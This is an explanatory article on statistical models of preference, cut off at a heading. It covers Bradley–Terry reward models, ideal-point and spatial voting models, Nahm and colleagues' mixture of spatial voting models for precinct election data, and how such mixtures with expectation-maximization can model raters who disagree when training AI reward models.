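# Mixtures of ideal-point models for learning reward models from raters who disagree

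## What are ideal-point models, reward models and mixtures?

An ideal-point model is a statistical model of choice that places people and options in the same space. It assumes that each person prefers the option nearer to their ideal point, the position where they would most like an option to be. Psychologists devised the model in the mid-twentieth century to study how people rank things, and political scientists later used it to describe how voters choose between candidates. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used it to build reward models, which score an AI system's responses so that developers can train the system to give better ones.

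A mixture of ideal-point models describes a population in which people want different things. Such populations matter to AI developers because the people who compare AI responses for them often disagree, and the usual way of building a reward model treats this disagreement as noise.

### From pairwise feedback to a reward model

Developers can check a sum or a computer program against a right answer, but not the tone of a letter or the length of an explanation. For these they collect pairwise feedback, in which a person, the rater, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The main reason for this method, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good response from a bad one than to write a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey with the same title, give an example from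 PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, in which models were asked who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date, and the rater preferred that response.

Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to another. In its early work, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but its researchers trained the reward model only on which response the rater preferred.

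Those wins and losses then have to become scores. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on the subject, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model for this, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $i$ a score $s_i$ and makes the chance of a win depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Adding ten to every score would change none of these figures, so the answers determine only the differences between scores.

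Developers need to score new responses as well as old ones, so they fit a function that can score any response. They take a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the whole model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the simplest version, where the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, this is logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. Developers then use the reward model in place of the raters, training their AI system to produce high-scoring responses and penalising it for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

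The formula has a subscript for the response but none for the rater, so all raters share one set of scores. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), which applies ideal points to this problem, describes the standard practice as assuming "a homogeneous preference shared by all humans", and Liu and colleagues likewise note that the model treats all raters as having the same preference mechanism. If 60 raters in 100 choose one response over another, the Bradley–Terry model assigns every rater a 60% chance of choosing it. That may be right if the two responses are close and every rater wavers, but it is wrong if 60 raters are sure they prefer one response and 40 are sure they prefer the other.

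One common refinement distinguishes between raters by multiplying the gap in scores by a reliability parameter $\beta$ that differs from rater to rater, so that careful raters follow the scores closely and careless ones choose almost at random. But as long as $\beta$ is positive, all raters still have the same order of preference. The model can therefore represent someone who wants shorter answers than most raters do only as an unreliable rater.

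### Ideal points and bisectors

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model in 1950. He placed people and options on one line and assumed that each person ranks the options by their distance from that person's own point, the ideal point. Folding the line at the ideal point puts the options in that person's order of preference, starting from the fold. Coombs called his method unfolding because it works backwards from many people's rankings to the line.

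Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, describe the ideal point as a hypothetical perfect item that meets all of a person's criteria. They contrast this with models in which a person likes or dislikes each feature to some degree. In those models, more of a feature the person likes is always better, whereas with an ideal point, too much of it can be as bad as too little. Most people surely feel this way about the length of an answer.

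Political scientists call the same geometry the spatial voting model, in which voters choose the candidate nearest to them. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces its formal origins to Duncan Black's work on committees in 1948. Most people associate the model with Anthony Downs, who argued in 1957, drawing on remarks by Harold Hotelling, that two parties competing for a majority will converge on the centre. Enelow and Hinich (1984) made the approach a textbook subject in *The Spatial Theory of Voting*. They assumed that voters choose among candidates or policies out of self-interest, and contrasted this with explanations of voting from social psychology.

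AI responses can be placed on a line by how much detail they give. Response A gives only the answer and lies at 0, response B adds some explanation and lies at 1, and response C is exhaustive and lies at 2. When choosing between A and B, a rater picks the one nearer their ideal point. Raters with ideal points below 0.5, such as 0 or 0.3, pick A, and those above 0.5 pick B. The midpoint, 0.5, is the bisector of the pair. A single choice shows which side of the bisector a rater's ideal point is on, but not how far it is from the bisector.

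Even that inference requires distance to count equally in both directions. Miller distinguishes this assumption, called Euclidean preferences, from a weaker one called single-peaked preferences. Under the weaker assumption, liking falls with distance on both sides of the ideal point but may fall faster on one side. A rater who minds surplus detail more than missing detail could have single-peaked preferences that aren't Euclidean. If that rater chose A over B, we could conclude only that the rater's ideal point is below 1, B's position.

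With two dimensions, say detail and formality, the bisector is a line, and with more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent flat boundary in a larger space. Massimino and Davenport give the algebra. For a rater at $x$ and responses at $p$ and $q$,

$$\|x-q\|^2 - \|x-p\|^2 = 2(p-q)\cdot x + \|q\|^2 - \|p\|^2$$

and the rater prefers $p$ when this quantity is positive. The squared terms in $x$ cancel. What remains is linear in $x$, and a linear expression changes sign across a flat boundary.

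Three responses form three pairs, with bisectors at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the example. These cut the line into four stretches, and everyone within a stretch has the same order of preference:

- below 0.5: A, B, C
- from 0.5 to 1: B, A, C
- from 1 to 1.5: B, C, A
- above 1.5: C, B, A

Three items have six possible orders, and the model rules out the two that put B last. A rater who prefers both a bare answer and an exhaustive one to something in between has no ideal point on this line.

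### Noise and link functions

Real answers do not switch cleanly at the bisector. People misread and change their minds, and a rater close to the halfway mark could go either way. The noisy version of the model allows for this with a link function, an increasing function $h$ that turns a difference in squared distances into a probability. For a rater with ideal point $a$ and responses at $x_i$ and $x_j$,

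$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = h\left(\|x_j - a\|^2 - \|x_i - a\|^2\right), \qquad h(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $i$ is the nearer response, the difference is positive and the rater has a more than one-half chance of choosing it. Chen and colleagues explain that a large difference makes the choice easy, so the answer is less noisy.

The choice of $h$ depends on the assumed distribution of people's errors. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, estimate the ideal points of members of the US Congress from their votes, and derive $h$ from a model of how they vote. Each legislator assigns one utility to voting yea and another to voting nay, and chooses the vote with the higher utility. A vote's utility is minus the squared distance between the legislator's ideal point and the policy that the vote stands for, plus a random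 error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and $h$ is the logistic function. Normally distributed errors lead to the probit link, a very similar S-shaped curve.

For a rater at 0, with a logistic link and errors of unit scale, the difference in squared distances is 1 for A against B, 3 for B against C and 4 for A against C, so the rater chooses the shorter response 73%, 95% and 98% of the time. The rater is much surer about B against C than about A against B, even though the two pairs are equally far apart. This is because, on a line, the difference in squared distances is twice the gap between the two responses multiplied by the rater's distance from their midpoint, and the midpoint of B and C is three times as far from the rater as the midpoint of A and B.

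With the logistic link, the formula is again the Bradley–Terry model, with the negative squared distance as the score. The only difference is that the score now depends on the rater, through their ideal point $a$.

### Three meanings of "mixture"

In statistics, a mixture is a population made up of several groups, where the data do not record which group each observation came from. In work on ideal points, the word is used for three different arrangements that are easy to confuse.

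The plainest is a finite mixture of raters. There are $K$ types of rater, each type has its own ideal point, and each rater belongs to exactly one type. If type $k$ has ideal point $a_k$ and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population, then a rater picked at random prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, h\left(\|x_j - a_k\|^2 - \|x_i - a_k\|^2\right)$$

Nahm, Pentland and Krafft (2016), in *Inferring Population Preferences via Mixtures of Spatial Voting Models*, also use a finite mixture, but they sort precincts into types. Precincts are the smallest areas for which vote counts are public in the United States, and they had no record of how any individual voted. They assumed that precincts fall into clusters, four in their main results, and that all precincts in a cluster share one distribution of voters' ideal points, so voters within a precinct can differ a good deal.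 Each component of this mixture is therefore a bell curve of voters rather than one kind of person, as it would be in a mixture of raters.

Chen and colleagues use mixed membership. They posit $K$ prototypes, which are ideal points $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that the whole population shares, and they place each rater at a weighted average of them:

$$a^{(i)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)} p_k$$

Each rater $i$ has weights $w_k^{(i)}$ that are never negative and add up to one, so a rater can sit on a prototype or anywhere between the prototypes. On its project page, *PAL* (2024) uses "mixture" only for this blending of prototypes. It uses "partition" for the simpler simulated populations in which every rater sits exactly on one prototype, though most statisticians would call that a finite mixture.

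Mixed membership and finite mixtures make different predictions. If two prototypes are at 0 and 2 on the scale of detail, a rater with equal weights under mixed membership is at 1 and likes B best. In a finite mixture with the same two points, an even chance between the types means we don't know which type the rater is. Raters of one type like A best and raters of the other like C best, so no rater likes B best.

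### Two groups and one score

Suppose the raters are a finite mixture of two types. Sixty percent have an ideal point of 0 and want the bare answer, and forty percent have an ideal point of 2 and want everything. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume they answer without noise.

| Pair | Bisector | Raters at 0 choose | Raters at 2 choose | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 | A | B | 60 to 40 |
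| A or C | 1 | A | C | 60 to 40 |
| B or C | 1.5 | B | C | 60 to 40 |

For each pair, A over B, B over C and A over C, the true preference rate is 60%. A developer who pools equal numbers of answers for each pair and fits one Bradley–Terry score per response gets about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores rank the responses A, B, C, as the raters at 0 do. They predict 57% for A over B and for B over C, and 63% for A over C, so each prediction is off by three percentage points. With a modest number of answers, a developer would attribute these errors to chance.

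You can't tell from the scores that forty raters in a hundred hold exactly the reverse order. The pooled model describes a typical rater who leans towards brevity and often wavers, but every rater in this population is certain. Majority voting loses the same information. Miller shows that with an odd number of voters on a line, and Euclidean preferences, one option beats another exactly when the median voter prefers it, so the other voters "in effect disappear from view". Here the median rater is at 0. This doesn't settle whether A should come first, since nobody ranks B last.

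A mixture with two types could represent these raters exactly, but a developer sees only the answers and does not know in advance that there are two types or where their ideal points are. Can we use a mixture of ideal-point models to infer, from people's choices between pairs of responses, what those people want and how many of them want it? The method was developed around voters choosing between candidates, so what goes wrong when paid raters choose between an AI system's answers?

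## How does a mixture of spatial voting models infer voters' preferences from election results?

Because ballots are secret, Nahm and colleagues had only vote totals by precinct and records of campaign donations, which give some idea of where the candidates stand. They set out to infer the distribution of voters' ideal points from these data. They offered the method as a cheaper alternative to surveys, and it also places voters and candidates on the same scale.

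Nahm (2015) wrote an earlier version of the work as a Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Measuring Political Preferences of the U.S. Voting Population*. Nahm noted there that political scientists disagreed about whether American voters had polarised.

### One vote share fits many distributions

Suppose the Democrat in a precinct is at −0.8 and the Republican at 1.0, on a line from liberal to conservative. The bisector is at 0.1, and voters to the left of it choose the Democrat. If the precinct's ideal points follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Democrat's share of the vote is

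$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.1-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the Democrat wins 62%, the fraction in brackets must be 0.3. But infinitely many pairs of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give 0.3, including these:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Democrat's share, bisector at 0.1 | Democrat's share, bisector at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | 62% | 79% |
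| −0.5 | 2 | 62% | 71% |
| −2.9 | 10 | 62% | 64% |

The precinct could be full of moderates or full of people far more extreme than either candidate. A second contest between more conservative candidates, with a bisector at 0.6, would distinguish these populations. Many of the moderates have ideal points between 0.1 and 0.6 and would switch to the Democrat. In the extreme, widely spread population, hardly anyone has an ideal point in that range, so the Democratic share would barely change.

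Snyder (2005), in *Estimating the Distribution of Voter Preferences Using Partially Aggregated Voting Data*, worked out the general result for districts that vote on ballot propositions. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to a district's vote share gives a quantity that is linear in the position of the bisector. In one dimension, if $m$ is the bisector and $y$ the share voting for the option on the left,

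$$\Phi^{-1}(y) = \frac{m-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The slope of this line is $1/\sigma$, and the line crosses zero where $m$ equals $\mu$. Two contests with different bisectors are therefore enough to determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$ if the ideal points are normally distributed.

Political scientists had good reason to estimate the spread of voters' preferences in a district as well as the mean, because an even vote split can come from two groups with distant views as easily as from many voters in the middle. Kernell (2009), in *Giving Order to Districts*, argued that the common practice of estimating a district's ideology from its presidential vote share gives systematically wrong estimates, and instead used several election returns per district to estimate the whole distribution. McCarty, Rodden and colleagues (2019), in *Geography, Uncertainty, and Polarization*, later found that the so-called moderate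 districts, which switch between the parties, often contain voters with very different preferences.

Kernell and Snyder get extra contests by observing the same district several times, whereas Nahm and colleagues pool precincts. In Nahm and colleagues' model, all precincts in one of the $K$ clusters share a distribution of ideal points. A cluster can include precincts from many congressional districts, each with its own pair of candidates, so many different bisectors divide that distribution.

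This works only if the model can infer from the same vote shares which precincts belong together. Say the Democrat wins 62% in a precinct where the bisector is at 0.1, and 79% in another where it is at 0.6. Both precincts could belong to one cluster with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, or they could equally well belong to two clusters with different means. The small number of clusters pushes the model towards grouping precincts together. If every precinct could have its own cluster, the model would again have to estimate two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation, from each precinct's single vote share.

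### From clusters to votes

Nahm and colleagues describe their model as a process that could have generated the election results:

1. Draw the clusters' weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way of choosing at random a set of non-negative numbers that add up to one.
2. Assign each precinct to a cluster, picking cluster $k$ with probability $\theta_k$.
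3. Give each voter in the precinct an ideal point, drawn from the bell curve of the precinct's cluster, with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$.
4. Have each voter vote for the candidate nearest to that ideal point.

Only the totals from the last step are public. Fitting the model means working backwards from them to the weights, means and standard deviations that would make those totals probable. Once these are known, the distribution of ideal points across the state is the weighted sum of the clusters' bell curves:

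$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \, \frac{1}{\sigma_k\sqrt{2\pi}} \, e^{-(x-\mu_k)^2/2\sigma_k^2}$$

Unlike a bell curve, such a sum can be skewed or have several peaks, which makes a mixture useful for studying polarisation. The weights reflect the number of precincts rather than the number of people, so if the precincts in one cluster are unusually large, that cluster needs a larger weight for $f$ to describe the electorate.

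### The likelihood, and a precinct worked through

A state has millions of voters, and the model gives each of them an unknown ideal point. Fortunately, none of these has to be estimated. A voter's ideal point affects the data only by being on one side of the bisector or the other, so we can integrate over all the places it might be. For a voter in precinct $i$, if the precinct belongs to cluster $k$, the integral of the bell curve up to the bisector is

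$$p_{ik} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right), \qquad m_i = \frac{D_i + R_i}{2}$$

where $D_i$ and $R_i$ are the positions of the Democrat and the Republican, with the Democrat on the left. Each voter in the precinct then votes Democratic with probability $p_{ik}$, independently of the others. If $d_i$ people voted for the Democrat and $r_i$ for the Republican, and we also sum over the clusters the precinct might belong to, the likelihood of all the results is proportional to

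$$\prod_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \, p_{ik}^{\,d_i} (1-p_{ik})^{r_i}$$

Suppose the candidates are again at −0.8 and 1.0, and 309 of 500 voters in a precinct chose the Democrat. One cluster has a mean of −0.2 and another a mean of −0.1, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the first cluster, $p$ is $\Phi(0.3)$, or 61.8%, which matches the observed share. In the second, it is $\Phi(0.2)$, or 57.9%. The result is about 4.7 times as probable under the first cluster. If these are the only clusters and they are equally common, the probability that the precinct belongs to the first is 82%. With 2,000 voters and the same share, the ratio would be nearly 500, and the assignment would be almost certain.

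The formula that Nahm and colleagues printed for the cut-point has an error. It uses half the difference between the candidates' positions instead of half their sum. This looks like a misprint, because they use the midpoint when they predict elections, as nearest-candidate voting implies. In the example, the printed formula puts the cut-point at 0.9, which raises the predicted Democratic share in the first cluster from 62% to 86%. Half the difference also stays the same if both candidates move to the right by the same amount, although such a move should win the Democrat votes.

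The model is also coarse. Within one congressional race, every precinct has the same bisector, so all precincts in a cluster have the same expected share, and four clusters allow only four expected shares. Chance moves the result in a precinct of 500 voters by only about two percentage points either way, but real districts tend to have precincts all along the range from heavily Democratic to heavily Republican. The model can describe this variation only by assigning each precinct to the best-fitting of the four values, so we should expect it to be too confident about where precincts belong. Adding clusters would improve the fit but leave fewer precincts in each. Nahm and colleagues tried other numbers of clusters, and other shapes in place of the bell curve.

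### Three states and their candidates

The data came from the 2006, 2008 and 2010 congressional elections in Texas, New York and Ohio. Nahm and colleagues took the candidates' positions from campaign-finance scores, which Bonica (2014), in *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace*, built from over 100 million records of political donations. Candidates who draw on the same donors get similar scores. Because many donors give to candidates at several levels of government, Bonica can place members of Congress, governors, state legislators and the donors themselves on one scale. Challengers who have never held a seat have no record of votes in Congress, which would be a more direct guide to their positions.

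Ordinary voters are mostly missing from that scale because relatively few people donate, as *Toward an Ideological Common Space* (Warner, 2024) points out when extending the scale to citizens. The mixture of spatial voting models uses votes instead. Candidates are already on the scale, so each race shows how many voters fall on either side of a known point on it.

However, the estimate of this point is only as accurate as the candidates' scores. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, compared six measures of candidates' positions, including the campaign-finance scores. All six distinguish Democrats from Republicans well, but they agree only weakly with one another within each party, and they predict how members of Congress vote little better than party membership does. For example, Dave Reichert had one of the most liberal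 voting records among House Republicans in 2010, but the score based on his donors placed him in the party's conservative wing.

An error like that shifts the bisector. Suppose voters see the Republican in our example at 0.4, but the estimate from donation records is 1.0. The true bisector is then −0.2 instead of 0.1, and a precinct with a mean of −0.2 would split evenly. A researcher relying on the records would expect the Democrat to win 62% there, and would conclude from the even split that the precinct is more conservative than it is.

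### Agreement with surveys

Nahm and colleagues checked their results against surveys in which people placed themselves on an ideological scale, and found correlations of 0.31 and 0.25. Their results correlated at 0.41 with other researchers' existing estimates for congressional districts, which were based on survey answers.

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.31 means that one measure accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other, and 0.41 corresponds to about 17%. The existing district estimates correlated with the same surveys at 0.65 and 0.72, so much closer agreement was possible, even though self-placement is a crude measure and people use the labels "liberal" and "conservative" in different ways. The comparison does favour the district estimates somewhat, because they and the surveys both come from asking people questions and may share the same errors. Even so,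 the gap is large enough that I would not use the mixture in place of a survey where one exists.

The correlations test only whether the model puts more conservative places further to the right. They don't test whether it gets the spread of opinion or the number of humps right, though estimating these is what sets the model apart from a simple vote share. Nahm and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate the shapes of their distributions.

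### Are voters more polarised than candidates?

A population can be called polarised when it has split into two camps, so its distribution has two peaks, or when its members are far apart, so its variance is large. Candidates for Congress are polarised in the first sense, with Democrats on one side, Republicans on the other and few in between. Nahm and colleagues found that the electorates in their three states were less clearly two-peaked than the candidates but had a larger variance. Taken literally, this means that the voters form no distinct camps, yet many of them are more extreme than any candidate they can vote for.

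The estimated variance of voters' ideal points is large enough to raise doubts. In Ohio in 2008, their estimated standard deviation was 74, against about 1 for candidates. If voters followed a single bell curve that wide, only about 1% of them would lie between a Democrat at −0.8 and a Republican at 1.0. But in a mixture, a single cluster with a weight of 5% and a standard deviation of 331 could produce the overall figure of 74, even if all the other clusters had standard deviations near 1.

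Nahm and colleagues explain that the tails of the distribution are nearly non-identifiable, meaning that the data hardly constrain them. All the bisectors lie among the candidates, and a voter far to the left of every bisector votes Democratic in every race, whether their ideal point is −5 or −500. In the table above, if the Democrat's share in the second contest had been one percentage point lower, the estimated standard deviation would rise from 1 to 1.07 in the first row and from 10 to 21 in the last.

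When many parameter values fit the same shares, a more candid approach is to report the upper and lower bounds of those values, as Bonnet, Galichon and colleagues (2021) do in *Yogurts Choose Consumers*. In one simulated market, any quality from 1 to 3 for one of the products was consistent with the same three market shares. They also applied the method to a spatial voting model of the 1999 European Parliament elections. For Ohio, reporting a range would have been far more informative than reporting the number 74.

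Weak identification makes the estimated spread imprecise, but not necessarily too large. Several of the model's simplifications do tend to inflate it, because they flatten the relation between bisectors and vote shares, and the model fits a flatter relation with a wider spread.

Nahm and colleagues were worried about party-line voting in particular. If people vote for their party whoever its candidate is, a more conservative pair of candidates doesn't change the vote shares. The slope $1/\sigma$ is then zero, and the estimate of $\sigma$ goes to infinity. There is some evidence of this for 2008, one of their election years. In *Partisan Bias, Political Information and Spatial Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, Jessee (2010) found that partisans leaned strongly towards their own party's nominee, beyond what their positions would explain.

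Errors in the candidates' scores tend to have the same effect, since part of the apparent movement in the bisector is then only noise, to which voters do not respond. So do voters' own mistakes. Snyder's model allows for these by adding a random error to each voter's comparison of the two options, and lets its size differ between propositions. Few Californians in 1978 can have misunderstood Proposition 13, which cut property taxes, but most probably knew little about a 1982 proposal to let counties merge their courts. In one dimension, with options a distance $\delta$ apart and an error of standard deviation $\tau$ in the difference of squared distances, the spread that shows up in the vote shares is

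$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{4\delta^2}}$$

Nahm and colleagues' model has no such error term, so any mistakes count as disagreement. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.5, the candidates are 1.8 apart, and a voter who agrees exactly with one of them still votes for the other 18% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would be about 1.1, more than twice the true value. The Bradley–Terry model has the opposite fault of treating disagreement between raters as noise.

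An exaggerated spread would also help to explain the missing humps. Two equally common bell curves centred at −1 and 1 produce two humps only if their standard deviation is below 1, so a model that overstates the width of its clusters will merge separate camps. Both findings about polarisation could come from this one error, and I don't think they tell us much about voters in Texas, New York or Ohio. The error has less effect on the estimates of where places lie relative to each other, but the surveys showed that those aren't very accurate either.

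### The assumptions behind the estimates

With individual ballots, some of these difficulties would ease. Lewis (2001), in *Estimating Voter Preference Distributions from Individual-Level Voting Data*, used them to infer the distribution of ideal points on a single dimension, with methods borrowed from the analysis of test scores. But most of what the precinct model takes for granted has nothing to do with secret ballots:

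- Voters and candidates share one issue space, here a single line, and everyone sees a given candidate at the same place on it.
- The researcher knows where the candidates are. Measurement error shifts the bisectors.
- Only distance matters, and it counts equally in both directions. There is no party loyalty and no valence, the kind of quality that all voters value, such as competence. If one candidate were plainly more competent, the cut-point would move away from the midpoint towards the other candidate.
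- Voters are sincere and make no mistakes. Each has a real preference and votes for the nearer candidate, without tactical voting, guessing or misreading.
- The people who vote are the people whose preferences we want to know. Those who stay at home leave no trace in the shares.
- Precincts in a cluster have the same distribution of ideal points, whichever candidates they face. This fails if candidates adapt to their districts. Where voters are a little more conservative than the rest of their cluster and the candidates are too, the bisector moves with the voters, the share stays put, and the model again infers too wide a spread.
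- The number of clusters is right, and ideal points within each cluster follow a bell curve. Snyder's results also require a symmetrical distribution within each district, and he warns that they are only approximate if the true one is skewed.
- Given the cluster, people vote independently. A local scandal or a church that mobilises its members would make neighbours' votes move together.
- The bisectors vary enough, and lie in the right places, to show the shape of the distribution. Nothing can be learned about how voters are arranged beyond the outermost bisector, except how many of them there are.

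## How does the voting model become a reward model?

Some of the precinct model's difficulties arise because researchers cannot choose the candidates in an election, and the secret ballot stops them from following a voter from one race to the next. A company that collects pairwise feedback can choose which responses raters compare and can track each rater across comparisons. To adapt the model, we replace each part of an election with its nearest equivalent in a rating task.

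| Election | Pairwise feedback | What carries over | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Rater | Each has an ideal point and picks the nearer option | The secret ballot: a company can store all of a rater's answers under one identifier |
| Two candidates | Two responses to one prompt | A bisector separates those who prefer one from those who prefer the other | Parties, and candidates who suit their district: the company decides which pairs to show |
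| Candidate's position, from donations | Response's embedding | The options have coordinates before anyone chooses | Donors: a language model supplies the coordinates, and raters may not care about most of them |
| Vote share | Share of raters choosing A | It estimates how many ideal points lie on A's side of the bisector | The crowd: hundreds of voters judge the same two candidates, but often only one rater judges a pair of responses |
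| Precinct | A rater, or a batch of raters | It belongs to exactly one group, and its choices indicate which | Geography, and (if the unit is one rater) differences of opinion within the unit |
| Cluster of precincts | Type of rater | It has a weight, and its members share parameters | The spread $\sigma$: raters of one type share a single ideal point |

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists.

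The equivalent of a precinct depends on what the company recorded. If it recorded only which batch an answer came from, such as a country or a contractor, the equivalent is the batch. Ideal points then vary within each batch, and the precinct likelihood applies unchanged. If the company kept raters' identifiers, the equivalent can be the individual rater. Each rater has one ideal point, so the model needs no bell curve of ideal points for each one. The rest of this section assumes the company kept identifiers.

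With identifiers, the company has linked answers, meaning two or more answers known to come from the same rater. Several answers from one rater can narrow that rater's ideal point to an interval if the bisectors are in different places.

When candidates suit their districts, the bisectors follow the voters. If the company picks pairs of responses at random, the bisectors don't follow the raters in this way, though they do again if raters write their own prompts. The responses still have to vary by the right amount. Massimino and Davenport analyse responses drawn at random from a bell curve. If the curve is too narrow, nearly all the bisectors pass close to its centre, and we can't tell from them how far a rater is from the centre. If it is too wide, many bisectors miss the region where raters lie.

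### An ideal point is a set of weights

Reward models usually score a response by a weighted sum of features, which doesn't look much like a distance. The two are closely related, however. Take a rater with ideal point $u$ and a response at $x$, and expand the negative squared distance:

$$-\|x-u\|^2 = 2u\cdot x - \|x\|^2 - \|u\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every response this rater sees, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. We can drop it and write the rater's score as

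$$s_u(x) = 2u\cdot x - \|x\|^2$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the response's coordinates, with weights $2u$ that differ from rater to rater. The second is a quadratic penalty that all raters share. With a logistic link, the ideal-point model is a Bradley–Terry model with personal linear weights and one extra feature, $\|x\|^2$, on which everyone has a weight of −1. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses the general version, in which each type of rater has its own linear weights on shared features.

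Here are the scores for the three responses from the earlier example, with the bare answer A at 0, B at 1 and the exhaustive answer C at 2:

| Ideal point | Weight on detail | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Without the quadratic term, the rater at 1 would score the responses 0, 2 and 4 and would like C best. Nobody could like B best, because raters with a positive weight on detail would rank the responses C, B, A and raters with a negative weight would rank them A, B, C. The quadratic term makes the score rise until $x$ reaches $u$ and fall after that, so a response can have too much of a feature. It is also why the rater in the first row, who puts no weight on detail, still prefers brevity.

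The same algebra separates a rater's taste from carelessness, which the pooled model in the first section could not do. A rater's reliability $\beta$ multiplies the whole score, so the weights become $2\beta u$ on the coordinates and $-\beta$ on the quadratic feature. A developer who fits both weights freely to one rater's answers might get 3 and −1, which puts the ideal point at 1.5. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 would give the same ideal point but half the reliability.

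Fitting both weights also tests the assumption that the rater has an ideal point. If the weight on the quadratic feature is zero, more is always better (or always worse) and there is no ideal point. If it is positive, the rater prefers the extremes to the middle.

### Finding the types

Take the finite mixture of raters again, with ideal points $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and shares $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. Write $x_{ij}^{+}$ for the response that rater $i$ chose in their $j$-th answer, $x_{ij}^{-}$ for the one they rejected, $s_k$ for the score of type $k$, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ for the logistic function. The likelihood of all the answers is

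$$\prod_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_j \sigma\left(s_k(x_{ij}^{+}) - s_k(x_{ij}^{-})\right), \qquad s_k(x) = 2a_k\cdot x - \|x\|^2$$

This likelihood has the same form as the one for precincts. The product over a rater's answers is inside the sum over types because each rater keeps the same type across answers. Without rater identifiers, each answer would need its own sum over types, as though it came from a new person.

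If we knew each rater's type, we could simply fit every type to its own raters. If we knew the types' ideal points, we could work out which type each rater probably belongs to. Expectation-maximization, the standard algorithm for mixtures, alternates between the two. *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out its general form for preference data: compute the probabilities of the hidden variables under the current parameters, then choose the parameters that maximise the expected log-likelihood. For types of rater, the steps are:

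1. Guess the ideal points $a_k$ and the shares $\pi_k$.
2. For each rater, compute the probability of each type given the rater's answers. By Bayes' rule, this is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \sigma\left(s_k(x_{ij}^{+}) - s_k(x_{ij}^{-})\right)}{\sum_{l} \pi_l \prod_j \sigma\left(s_l(x_{ij}^{+}) - s_l(x_{ij}^{-})\right)}$$

3. Set each share $\pi_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over raters. Then refit each ideal point $a_k$ to everyone's answers, counting rater $i$'s answers with weight $\gamma_{ik}$.
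4. Repeat the second and third steps until the parameters settle.

If we know the responses' positions, refitting an ideal point $a_k$ is easy. The score is linear in $a_k$ and the quadratic term is a known number, so the refit is a weighted logistic regression. It has no local maxima below the global one where the algorithm could get stuck.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the current guess is that 60% of raters are at 0 and 40% are at 2. A rater chooses B over A, then B over C, then C over A. The middle columns show each type's chance of giving each answer.

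| Answer | If the rater is at 0 | If the rater is at 2 | Probability that the rater is at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 60% |
| B over A | 27% | 95% | 30% |
| B over C | 95% | 27% | 60% |
| C over A | 2% | 98% | 3% |

The first answer lowers the probability from 60% to 30%, which is $0.6 \times 0.27$ divided by $0.6 \times 0.27 + 0.4 \times 0.95$. The second answer returns it to exactly 60%. After the third, the rater almost certainly belongs to the type at 2, so when the algorithm refits the ideal points, it gives this rater a weight of 0.97 for that type and 0.03 for the type at 0.

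Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that the method has no guarantees, and that the data identify the types only under further assumptions. The usual precaution is to start from several random guesses and keep the best result. Nahm and colleagues fitted their precinct model with a random search instead, but they also ran four searches from random starting points and kept the parameters with the highest probability.

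Our rater shows another weakness of the mixture. Their three answers give the order B, C, A, which belongs to an ideal point between 1 and 1.5, but neither type lies in that range. The mixture assigns a 97% probability to the rater being at 2, so it gives only a 29% chance that they would choose B over C again, although they have just done so. More types would help, but each would have fewer raters. Alternatively, the model could let raters lie between the types.

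### PAL-A: blending prototypes

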